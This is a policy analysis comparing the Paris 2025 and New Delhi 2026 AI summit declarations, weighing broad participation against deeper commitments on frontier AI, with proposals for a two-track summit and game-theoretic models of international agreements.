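Countries that do not build frontier AI still live with its effects, and many want things from international cooperation that have little to do with frontier models. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India called for access to AI for all, "especially the Global South", according to the Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The statement that the Élysée published proposed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and welcomed another, with the International Energy Agency, to study AI's energy use.

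In New Delhi, President Macron announced a tool for translation into Indian languages and dialects. He said that "no country is bound to serve only as a market" for foreign models, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He said that without investment, many of them would be "logged out" of the AI age.

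Washington can withdraw any access it offers, including through the American exports program, which Kratsios could cite in reply. In June 2026, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool some of their computing power, research and public purchasing, so that no single supplier or government can cut them off completely.

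Middle powers that go ahead without the United States would still depend heavily on American technology. Brookings notes that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks middle powers should bargain with Washington instead, because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. Carney objects to such bargaining because a country that negotiates alone with a dominant power is in a weak position and competes with its neighbors to be the most accommodating. Middle powers could make their own agreements and also bargain with Washington if they bargained as a group.

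Much of this cooperation does not need a summit declaration. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) describes a technology alliance between Canada and Germany, after which the Canadian AI company Cohere announced it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. The EU made separate agreements with South Korea and Brazil in June 2026. Poorer countries have less to offer in a bilateral deal and probably gain more from a forum open to everyone.

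### Legitimacy and the question of China

Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". This argument is about who has the right to make rules, regardless of their content. Uruguay made the same argument at the UN, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, when it asked for the fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance. Parmelin warned against a "monopoly or duopoly" of the United States and China and said that other countries must organize themselves. Governments may be more willing to follow rules they helped write, and a coalition that includes most of the world can claim to speak for the people affected.

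However, wide participation is hard to combine with Carney's flexible coalitions. France brought Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea into the preparations for the 2026 G7 summit, and the Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) observes that selective invitations raise questions about representation. The Council of Europe's convention has the same problem. Schneider says 55 countries from all over the world negotiated it, but Schwab and colleagues report that the eleven from outside the Council included none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

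Another worry is that China will gain influence over these majorities when the United States is absent. Komaitis grants "some truth" to this, because China has long called for developing countries to have a larger voice and has invested in their digital infrastructure. But he credits the Johannesburg declaration to India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, which in his view were pursuing their own priorities.

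Events since then have made the worry more serious. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The founders included Brazil (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026) and Indonesia (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Joining does not prove that a country will follow China's lead; Kazakhstan joined and also signed the Pax Silica declaration.

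Washington may try to prevent such double membership. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter saying that members of Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not name China, so it could also apply to a group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If American allies responded by giving up their own forums, developing countries would have fewer alternatives to the Chinese one. The danger from China is therefore a poor reason for other countries to stop meeting, though it does give Washington a good reason to attend.

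### Leaving the door open

Supporters of going ahead also point out that a country that refuses once can come back. Komaitis wrote after Johannesburg that the United States could "re-engage" and suggested starting at the New Delhi summit. The United States and the United Kingdom both signed there, so going ahead without them in Paris had not kept them away permanently.

The majority may not have drawn the two countries back, because the declaration's voluntary frameworks and the summit's development theme also suited American policy. Being outnumbered does not seem to trouble Washington much, since it had just accepted a 117 to 2 defeat at the UN. Keeping the process open to countries that stayed out makes it easy for them to return, but it also tempts the next host to weaken the text to win back a missing signature.

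Britain's return is less surprising. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts it among the middle powers that lead international work on AI, alongside Canada, France, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States is more likely to cooperate on narrow subjects. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a State Department official opposed global frameworks but saw possible benefits in working with allies on "real-world harms".

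If the United States never signed again, the argument about its return would fail, but the argument against waiting would be stronger because waiting would mean never acting. The signatories would still need to deal with jobs, energy and language, and would have more reason to secure their own access to AI. A common text could still help them align their laws, and wide participation would still give those laws legitimacy among the countries that helped shape them. Neither would give the signatories control over how American companies train their models.

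## The case that agreement must include the countries where frontier AI is built

Some campaigners, researchers and people inside the AI companies think the main purpose of an AI summit is to influence how the leading companies train their models. In their view, 60 or 90 signatures achieve little if the countries and companies that build frontier AI stay away, or if they attend and talk about something else. Bletchley satisfied them on both attendance and topic. Their main complaint about Paris was the topic, and they were making it before either the United States or the United Kingdom had refused to sign.

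### The criticism of Paris

The week before the summit, the news site Transformer published the full text of a draft declaration, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told the site that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Bradley thought signing it would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that if the United States declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Other critics later attributed Britain's refusal to deference to Washington, though Bradley had suggested considering it before the summit.

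The draft praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it did not follow up on them. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. Transformer pointed out that the draft did not mention thresholds. Ali Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, writes in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the declaration also leaves out the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The report had come out only a week before the summit.

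The French organizers seem to have deliberately left out these risks. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The companies did not raise the subject either. CSIS reports that the signatories of the Seoul commitments all used the stage to show new products and did not present their safety frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute, which urged countries not to sign, had asked the organizers in November 2024 for more dialogue between the United States and China, international "red lines" for AI development, and the inclusion of the Seoul commitments in the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (Bello, 2024). The leaked draft contained none of these. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration" (Taipei Times, 2025) and said the declaration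 ignored a scientific and political consensus about the risks of AI systems smarter than humans.

Critics like these welcomed the American and British refusals. The researcher Daniel Eth wrote that he was proud of both countries. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thought the text was worse than no text, and that Britain had refused for the right reason and the United States for the wrong one. He also wrote that the American delegation demanded the removal of any mention of the risks Eth wanted in the text, then refused to sign anyway because of the language on diversity. If so, including the country with the most frontier developers weakened the text on frontier risk.

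Other safety advocates were less negative. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, called the proposed observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", though he wanted stronger efforts against systemic risks.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with the critics that the summit had failed but did not ask governments to abandon the series. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that the next summit "should not repeat this missed opportunity" and listed three issues it should address. One was the effect on jobs of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wanted governments, which have far greater resources than a company, to measure that effect and eventually make sure everyone shares in the gains. The job observatories proposed in the declaration would have partly met this request.

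Some European officials told CSIS they were considering going further and asking for no more summits, given the lack of tangible results. They would have concentrated on existing commitments: the UN's Global Digital Compact, its planned scientific panel, and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had launched in 2018. This would have saved effort, but it would not have brought in the United States, which later voted against appointing the panel's members.

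### A core track and a wide track

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), published a week before the Paris summit, is the most detailed plan for restoring the focus on frontier AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, led the work. The paper's 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who organized Bletchley as the British prime minister's adviser on AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, two employees of Google DeepMind, five researchers at Chinese institutions, and Bello of the Future of Life Institute. Not every author agrees with every recommendation, according to the paper.

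They think the first two summits succeeded because they covered a subject no other forum specialized in, met often, and pressed companies and governments to act. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which they say worked partly because its scope was clear. A summit that covers every AI topic, as Paris did, needs a much larger group of technology companies and can be drawn into other disputes, such as the regulation of social media. But covering only danger makes a summit look negative and puts off countries that mainly want the benefits.

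The proposal would split the summit in two. The first track would deal only with advanced AI, defined as systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of expert talent or regulatory frameworks. Members would review these criteria periodically. The proposal lists 16 likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would also join, as observers if governments wanted to reserve membership for states.

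The second track would cover uses of AI in the public interest and would be open to many more countries. The host would set its agenda and invite participants, and the core members could propose others. If a summit issued a political declaration, the proposal is to concentrate diplomatic effort on the first track, though the second could still produce other results.

The Bletchley summit had already worked roughly like this. Ministers from every participating country met on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders agreed a separate statement on testing on the second. The proposal would make this division permanent and give the smaller group control over much of the summit series.

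Core members would choose the hosts from among themselves two years in advance. Hosting would rotate between regions, and countries in the region whose turn it was would bid. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a troika. A steering committee of core members would keep a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda of the first track, but each host would have the final say over what its own summit produced.

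Velasco and colleagues considered three kinds of secretariat. If the host does nearly everything, as in the G7, the process is cheap and flexible, but records and experience are lost when the next host takes over. An independent secretariat inside an international organization would provide the most continuity and could track whether governments keep their promises. But it would need funding and long negotiations, and some countries might not trust the organization that housed it. China, for example, is not a member of the OECD. Velasco and colleagues prefer the third option, a small team that stays from one summit to the next and works alongside staff appointed by the host. Governments could enlarge it later if the summit series grew.

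Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts from the core countries would meet to discuss new scientific findings, check progress on earlier promises and prepare for the next summit. After Paris, De Zoete wrote in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025) that "we can't wait 12 months" and called for full summits every six months, even if they were small or partly virtual, because companies were now releasing new models every quarter.

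The authors also proposed a timetable. In the first six months, governments would name the next three hosts and begin setting up the secretariat. In the next six, they would settle the rules on participation, start joint planning between hosts, and arrange regular contact with the UN.

### The position in July 2026

Eighteen months later, governments had carried out only a small part of this plan. In an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report that the series has grown in scale and participation and has hosts through 2028. But its governance is still informal, its agenda depends on the host, and each host improvises a secretariat. They say this limits the series' long-term effect on policy. They again call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and separate technical meetings.

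Governments have therefore made the changes that required no one to give up control. A host can on its own invite more countries, and naming a future host requires nothing from the other governments. A core group would have to turn countries away, and a steering committee would take power from the next host, which usually wants to use the summit for its own priorities. The authors had anticipated this problem in 2025, when they wrote that securing lasting political will would matter more than any particular design.

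The choice of hosts also shows a difficulty with the original plan. Its rules allow only core members to host, and Switzerland, the host for 2027, is not on its list of likely members. Yet the plan also recommends neutral venues, because the major AI powers are more likely to attend them. According to NDTV, Switzerland says it wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue on AI, so a host outside the proposed core may build some of what the plan called for.

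Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* also finds that the summits lack a governing framework, a central secretariat and a coordinating body. Partnership on AI, a non-governmental organization, has taken on some of a secretariat's work. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it promises to track the commitments made at past and future summits and to hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

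### Whether Washington would take part

The core track depends on the US government wanting to join it. When the Oxford group released the proposal, President Trump had been back in office for two weeks and Vance had not yet given his speech in Paris. Velasco and colleagues say it is essential that the major AI powers participate, but they do not say what the other members should do if the United States stays out. Their only specific suggestion for attracting the major powers is to use neutral venues, but American objections to global governance have little to do with the venue.

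Without the United States, the core track would lose much of its purpose. Most of the 16 likely members do not have a leading frontier developer and would qualify through their talent or regulation. The remaining members would be China and a group of middle powers. Excluding other countries would also be harder to justify, because the main argument for a small group is that its members can act on the problem.

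Washington's record since 2025 offers a little encouragement. The hotline with China and the Pax Silica meetings suggest that the US government might be more interested in a limited technical meeting about a specific danger than in a declaration open to everyone. A permanent team and a steering committee with a long-term agenda would be much less attractive, since they resemble the international bodies that Kratsios and other officials oppose. The 2025 memo acknowledges that too much formality could deter governments, and suggests starting with a light structure and adding to it. The update may be right that the series needs a more mature institution, but that would mean more of the formality Washington dislikes.

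China would be a second difficulty. Its government favors multilateral governance of AI and promoted its own Global AI Governance Initiative in New Delhi, where a vice-minister of science and technology led its delegation, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the two countries have since moved further apart. The hotline shows that their governments can agree on a narrow safety measure when they see a need for one, but that agreement was bilateral, so it is weak evidence that they would do the same in a group of 16.

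Even if the United States and the United Kingdom both joined, they might not discuss frontier risk. The proposal reserves a track for the subject, but its members would set the agenda, and the United States would be the most powerful of them. Judging by Vance's speech in Paris, it would not put safety first. The Seoul promise on thresholds lapsed even though the United Kingdom had co-hosted that summit. Both countries' membership is therefore necessary for what the safety critics want, but it is not enough.

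Safety-minded governments could instead work together without waiting for the others. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, RUSI, a British defense think tank, suggests that Britain's refusal in Paris may have been a defense of the Bletchley legacy, and that Britain and the EU could form an "AI risk management bloc". They could probably do useful work, since Britain has a well-established testing institute and the EU has a law that covers general-purpose models. But RUSI accepts that neither can solve international governance alone, and the safety critics' original objection also applies to such a bloc, because most frontier developers would be outside it.

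### The countries outside the core

The plan's other weakness is that most of the world would share the risks but have no say in decisions about them. None of the 16 likely members is in Africa or Latin America. Thirteen participants in the Bletchley summit are missing from the list, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Omitting Kenya is particularly odd, because the memo lists it as a member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

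The paper acknowledges that a small group would probably lose some perceived legitimacy, and it mentions the familiar criticism of "a small club of rich countries". It responds that countries outside the core could join the second track, that the core would keep in regular contact with the UN, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with broader AI issues.

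These answers would give outsiders information and a place to discuss how they want to use AI, but no influence over the first track. The second track would not cover the governance of advanced AI. Contact with the UN would consist of coordinating schedules and sharing information, and the proposal does not include letting other countries see the core group's drafts or object to them.

Developing countries have also complained about the existing system. The South Centre is an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, and its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) says that the growing number of high-level AI events has helped marginalize many of those countries' priorities. It cites the New Delhi summit as proof that a summit can put their needs at the center. A two-track summit would keep a place for those needs but move the main diplomatic effort back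 to the smaller group.

The UN now offers a more inclusive alternative to the summits. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and Guterres said it gives every country "a seat at the table" (quoted in Inegbedion, *The fever in Geneva*). A week earlier, the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, had warned in a preliminary report that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. The summits are therefore no longer the only place where governments can hear about frontier risks, but a testing agreement with a handful of companies would be hard to negotiate in a dialogue among nearly all the world's governments.

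A small group is easier to defend if the duties it creates bind only its own members. If the core countries agreed to test models more thoroughly before release, people everywhere would be safer, and no outside government would give anything up. A small group is harder to defend when it decides how much risk is acceptable. Its members would receive most of the profits from frontier AI, so they might accept dangers that Kenya or Brazil would not.

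Giving companies seats in the core makes this conflict of interest worse. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes "corporate capture" at another AI summit, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, where almost half of one year's speakers came from technology companies. The paper calls for civil society groups to help design the agenda. Global Network Initiative wants governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together in "mingled tracks", whereas the Oxford proposal gives companies a place in the core and leaves most other groups to the wider track. Velasco and colleagues argue that companies bring technical knowledge and are more likely to carry out an agreement they helped make. Both points are reasonable, since only the companies know some of the facts regulators need. Velasco and colleagues also warn that particular interests could capture a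 steering committee, but they propose no rules on conflicts of interest.

Some of the regional imbalance would be easy to correct. The memo mentions geographical diversity as a factor in choosing a small group but leaves it out of the suggested criteria for the core. The African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration and could represent its members in the core track, much as the EU would, but the memo does not suggest this.

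## What their signature costs: the Paris and New Delhi texts compared

The declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom signed in New Delhi is weaker than the one they refused to sign in Paris. It has nothing on human rights or market concentration, and it never uses the word "governance". The texts clearly show these differences, but there is much less evidence that India gave these things up to get the two signatures.

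### The Paris statement

The final version from the Élysée has six numbered paragraphs and about 800 words. The opening paragraphs set the aim of narrowing digital divides and call for AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The third paragraph acknowledges work on AI by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The same paragraph lists six priorities: access to AI, openness and safety, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and coordination in international governance.

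Nine countries, named in a footnote, launched the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and recognized the need for a network of observatories on jobs. None of these three actions deals with market concentration or the dangers of advanced models.

In the fourth paragraph, the participants call for "a global reflection" on questions such as safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirm their commitment to start two UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI governance and the scientific panel. In the fifth, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the only risk they promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity". The sixth lists other meetings where they could follow up.

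Critics called this text vague at the time, with good reason. Human rights, for instance, appear mainly as a subject for reflection, and no government promises any specific action to protect them.

### The New Delhi declaration

The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs is about 900 words long, with a preamble, seven thematic sections and a conclusion. The preamble calls for more international cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". Each thematic section contains general remarks on its theme and mentions one or more initiatives connected with the summit.

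The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is about access to basic AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another, and the Trusted AI Commons collects technical tools and benchmarks and comes with a guidance note. A network of scientific institutions would pool research capabilities, and a platform that still had no name would help countries share ways of using AI for "social empowerment". The declaration also mentions two sets of guiding principles, on retraining workers and on resilient and efficient AI, and two playbooks, on workforce development and on infrastructure.

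That makes ten items, more than the Paris statement has. The New Delhi text describes eight of them as voluntary, and the other two are playbooks, which are clearly not rules. The text does not say which country or organization is responsible for any of the ten. An outsider checking on the Paris platform could at least start with its nine founders.

The Indian Express' *India AI Impact Summit* reported that the signatories had "agreed to" the Charter, but in the declaration they only "take note of" it. This means they acknowledge that the Charter exists without promising to support it or take part in it.

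### The same points in both texts

The counts below cover the title, headings and body of each text, without footnotes or lists of signatories.

| Point | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Human rights" | 3 | 0 |
| "Inclusive" | 5 | 0 |
| "Gender" | 1 | 0 |
| "Sustainable" | 6 | 0 |
| "Market concentration" | 1 | 0 |
| "Safe" or "safety" | 6 | 0 |
| "Secure" or "security" | 2 | 4 |
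| "Governance" | 5 | 0 |
| UN bodies and processes | General Assembly, UNESCO, Global Digital Compact, Global Dialogue, scientific panel and others | None |
| Earlier AI summits | Bletchley and Seoul | None |
| "Launched" | 3 | 0 |
| "Reaffirmed" | 1 | 0 |
| "Take note of" | 1 (as "take notes of") | 6 |
| "Voluntary" | 1 | 10 |
| "Non-binding" | 0 | 3 |

Because the New Delhi declaration does not mention governance, the EU and the United States could both sign it and describe it in opposite ways. On 20 February 2026, the European Commission said that the EU's endorsement would reaffirm its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The same day, Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global AI governance.

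The repeated "voluntary" in the New Delhi declaration gives a government an answer if campaigners later say it is neglecting the Charter. The repetition did not change the declaration's legal status, since the Paris statement was not binding either. The Paris statement uses the word only once, for promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, and not for any of its own initiatives.

Some subjects in the Paris text remain in the New Delhi text under other names. The New Delhi text doesn't mention "sustainable" AI, but it acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and stresses the importance of energy-efficient systems. It also drops "inclusive", though much of it is about making AI affordable and available to all countries. Its nearest equivalent to the Paris language on market concentration is the section on democratizing AI resources. Indian officials told The Indian Express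 that this focus would counter a trend in the West of a few companies and individuals controlling the technology. The declaration doesn't mention those companies or suggest limiting their power.

The loss is greater on safety. TIME describes the summits as originally a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, but the New Delhi text identifies no such threat. It says only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and it recognizes the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". British ministers had complained that the Paris text did not deal sufficiently with national security, and the word "security" does not appear in it. The New Delhi text does use the word, but to refer to the security of AI systems, a much narrower subject.

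The New Delhi declaration is better than the Paris statement on a few points, particularly for countries trying to adopt AI. It covers internet connectivity, the training of public officials, AI literacy and access to research infrastructure, which the Paris statement treats briefly or leaves out. Neither text sets a deadline, promises a sum of money or places a duty on an AI company, so most of the Paris passages missing from the New Delhi declaration had only acknowledged an issue. The more serious losses were the named founders and the commitment to the UN bodies, because outsiders could check them.

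### The last changes to the drafts

Washington and London probably did not demand weaker wording at the summit itself, because the final text is nearly identical to the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February. Apart from the placeholders, the differences are small edits to the English, such as "work to foster" for "work to fostering". The draft already contained every "voluntary" and every "take note of", and it already left out human rights and the UN.

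Proofreading seems to have continued after governments endorsed the text. The version released on 21 February, which appears in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026), still contains the grammatical error "work to fostering".

The Indian government delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect more signatures. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) quotes the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying there was "huge consensus" on the text. It had more than 70 signatories by then, and he hoped to pass 80.

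Any bargaining over the substance must have happened before 10 February. The draft circulated that day was marked "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. Comparing it with its predecessor would show whether India had ever proposed language on human rights or the UN. If India had, someone presumably objected, though the drafts might not show who.

France made further small changes to the Paris text in the last days of drafting. After 7 February, it replaced the Élysée statement's sentence on mapping AI governance with a weaker one and added a footnote linking the proposed dialogues on governance to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process. The United States and the United Kingdom still refused to sign.

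### Whether India weakened the text for Washington

MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, observes that the New Delhi wording on security and voluntary measures matches the Trump administration's positions, but does not report that American negotiators asked for it. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, also identifies no passage that India changed at American request. The Indian Express calls the declaration a diplomatic victory because India "managed to convince" a wide range of countries, but India could have persuaded them to sign without rewriting the text for them.

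The most specific claim about American demands comes from thezvi, who writes that the US delegation had frontier risks removed from the Paris text before refusing to sign. If this is true, France made a concession and got nothing for it.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, told AFP that the endorsement of the US government, which had "held out in Paris", shows that the agenda is "AI-industry approved" and does not meaningfully protect the public. The American signature is good evidence that the text places no unwelcome burden on American companies. But it cannot show whether India weakened a stronger draft to win over Washington or wrote a weak one for its own reasons that Washington then supported.

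India had its own reasons. It had made development the theme of the summit, which suited a declaration about access and skills. It also wanted a long list of signatories, and it got one. Of the 57 countries on the Élysée's first list, 50 signed again in New Delhi. The seven that did not sign again include South Africa, Thailand and Nigeria, which had helped found the Paris platform. Forty countries on the New Delhi list had not been on the French one, including Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Myanmar as well as the United States and the United Kingdom. Some of those governments may also have preferred a text that left out human rights.

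India co-chaired the Paris summit, and both India and China signed its statement, so neither had an absolute objection to the language that later disappeared. This makes it somewhat more likely that the change had something to do with the new signatories, but it doesn't point to the United States in particular.

The United States may also have signed for reasons outside the text. During the summit, it signed a bilateral declaration on AI with India, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and India joined Pax Silica the same week. Those agreements gave the US government less reason to embarrass its host by refusing a harmless multilateral one.

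Stuart Russell, who wants binding rules, was milder than Kak. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all. The Paris statement would also have met that low standard.

### The law of the least ambitious program

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed a general explanation for weak international agreements, which he called the law of the least ambitious program. When an arrangement requires the agreement of all significant parties, and governments judge it only on its own merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic party will accept. If three countries would accept rules of strength 8, 5 and 2 on some scale, and all three must agree, the rules will have a strength of 2.

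According to Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, this assumes that decisions need unanimity, that governments choose according to the consequences they expect, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal recognized that arguments, pressure or side-payments (benefits offered in exchange for agreement) can sometimes move a reluctant government. He later added that only "pivotal" parties have a veto in practice, because the others can go ahead without a party they do not need. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect after the United States had repudiated it.

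An AI summit has no unanimity rule, so the law applies only if the host treats a reluctant country's signature as indispensable. Hosts may be inclined to do so, since governments often appear to seek everyone's agreement when they don't have to. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus is the formal rule in 47% of cases but the practice in 79%.

Whether an agreement needs the United States depends on its subject. An agreement on testing frontier models would achieve little without American participation, but a network of job observatories or a commitment to the UN's scientific panel can work without it. The New Delhi declaration leaves out commitments that other countries could have kept without the United States, and it contains almost nothing on frontier models, where the American signature would have mattered most.

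Hovi and Sprinz also show that the outcome depends on what happens if governments fail to agree. The law rests on the assumption that each country goes back to deciding for itself. But in many organizations, the existing rules stay in force until members agree to change them, which protects ambitious rules once they exist. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, for example, any permanent member could block their removal. The AI summits have no such protection. Each host starts with a new document, so the Paris language on human rights dropped out of the next declaration without any government having to propose deleting it in public. If a new host had to start from the previous text and get agreement for each cut, the governments that wanted to keep a passage would have the advantage.

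The order of decisions also matters. Suppose one government wants a strong text and another wants a weak one, but both prefer either text to none. If they vote on the weak text first, the ambitious government can safely reject it, knowing the other will then accept the strong one. If they vote on the strong text first, the reluctant government rejects it for the same reason, and the weak text wins. Both results depend on neither government being willing to leave without a text. In Paris, the United States was willing to do so, and France therefore could not use the order of decisions against it.

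### Breadth and depth

Under Hovi and Sprinz's definition, stricter rules or more member countries can make a program more ambitious. They accept that this makes some programs hard to rank. The Paris statement has more content but fewer signatories than the New Delhi declaration, so ranking the two requires deciding how much content a wider membership is worth.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that an agreement that starts with a few committed members tends to become deeper than one that starts with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with a simplified example. Eleven countries, arranged from the most to the least willing to reduce pollution, vote on a single limit for all of them. If all eleven belong, the majority settles on the limit the sixth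 country prefers, but if only the five most willing belong, they settle on the stricter limit the third prefers. The founders can then admit other countries as those countries become more willing. The Oxford proposal for a small core of AI powers also favors a small group, but it selects members for their capabilities rather than their willingness.

Economists find a similar trade-off when they study the incentive to stay out. If some countries cut their emissions, all the others benefit without cutting their own, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to the rest. Scott Barrett concluded in 1994 that environmental agreements would therefore have either many members who promise little or a few who promise a lot, as VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes. The group that promises a lot can be very small. In one standard model that Harstad (2024) describes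 in *On International Cooperation*, at most three countries join.

A modest agreement may nevertheless be the better choice. Harstad shows that, because shallow agreements attract more participants, "modesty may pay". Barrett's later *Consensus Treaties* finds that, under a somewhat weaker assumption about rationality than the usual one, countries will often do better with a treaty that everyone joins, even if it requires less of each member. On this view, India could have been right to accept weaker language in exchange for more signatories. But even a shallow treaty in these models makes its members cut some emissions, and the New Delhi declaration requires nothing comparable of its signatories.

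Gilligan's answer to the trade-off is more useful to a summit host. He argues that the trade-off arises because the models make every member adopt the same policy. If an agreement can set a different level for each country, adding a reluctant one need not lower the others' commitments. In his model, a proposer invites a list of countries and suggests a separate commitment for each, and bargaining continues until every invited country accepts. Leaving out a reluctant country then only loses what it would have contributed. He cites the Kyoto Protocol, which set different emission limits for different members, and the GATT trade agreement of 1947, whose early members included some very protectionist countries.

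### A worked example

The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how the choice between breadth and depth might work for frontier AI. Suppose a text's strength runs from 0, if it changes nothing, to 10, if it imposes strict duties. Its effect is its strength multiplied by the share of the world's frontier AI that its signatories' developers produce.

| Text | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
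| Strong, willing countries only | 6 × 25% | 1.5 |
| Weak, nearly everyone | 2 × 90% | 1.8 |
| Very weak, nearly everyone | 1 × 90% | 0.9 |
| Two levels | (6 × 25%) + (2 × 65%) | 2.8 |

With these numbers, bringing in the reluctant countries is worthwhile if the text keeps a strength of 2 and a mistake if it falls to 1. The break-even strength is about 1.7. A host can therefore make some concessions to win a large country's signature, but if they weaken the text below that level, the agreement is worse than it would have been without that country.

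The result depends on how much frontier AI the willing countries have. If their share were 10%, the strong text would have an effect of 0.6, less than even the very weak one. At 40%, its effect would be 2.4, more than either of the weak texts. Since most frontier developers are American, a low share is more realistic when the United States stays out, which favors accepting a weaker text to include it.

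The two-level text does best because the willing countries keep their strong commitments while the others accept weaker ones. The American signature adds 1.3 without reducing the original 1.5, which is Gilligan's point applied to a declaration.

Both of the real declarations score low on this scale. The Paris statement only notes frontier developers' earlier voluntary commitments, and the New Delhi declaration only recognizes the importance of voluntary measures by industry. If a text's strength is close to zero, adding the United States as a signatory makes almost no difference to its effect on frontier AI.

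Among other simplifications, the calculation treats every promise by governments and companies as kept, but a text of strength 6 has no effect if nobody follows it. The calculation also counts things that would have happened anyway. For example, if US companies were already testing their models voluntarily, a US signature on a promise to let them do so would change nothing.

For many of the subjects in these declarations, such as human rights and the effects of AI on jobs, the number of people living in the signatory countries would be a better measure than share of frontier AI. By that measure, the Paris statement already covered a large part of the world, because China and India had signed it, so the loss of its language on human rights mattered more.

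Danger does not necessarily fall in proportion to the share of frontier AI that an agreement covers. If one company outside the agreement can release a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, covering 90% of frontier AI may leave most of that risk in place. In that case, including the last few developers and the government that can regulate them matters far more than the developers' share suggests.

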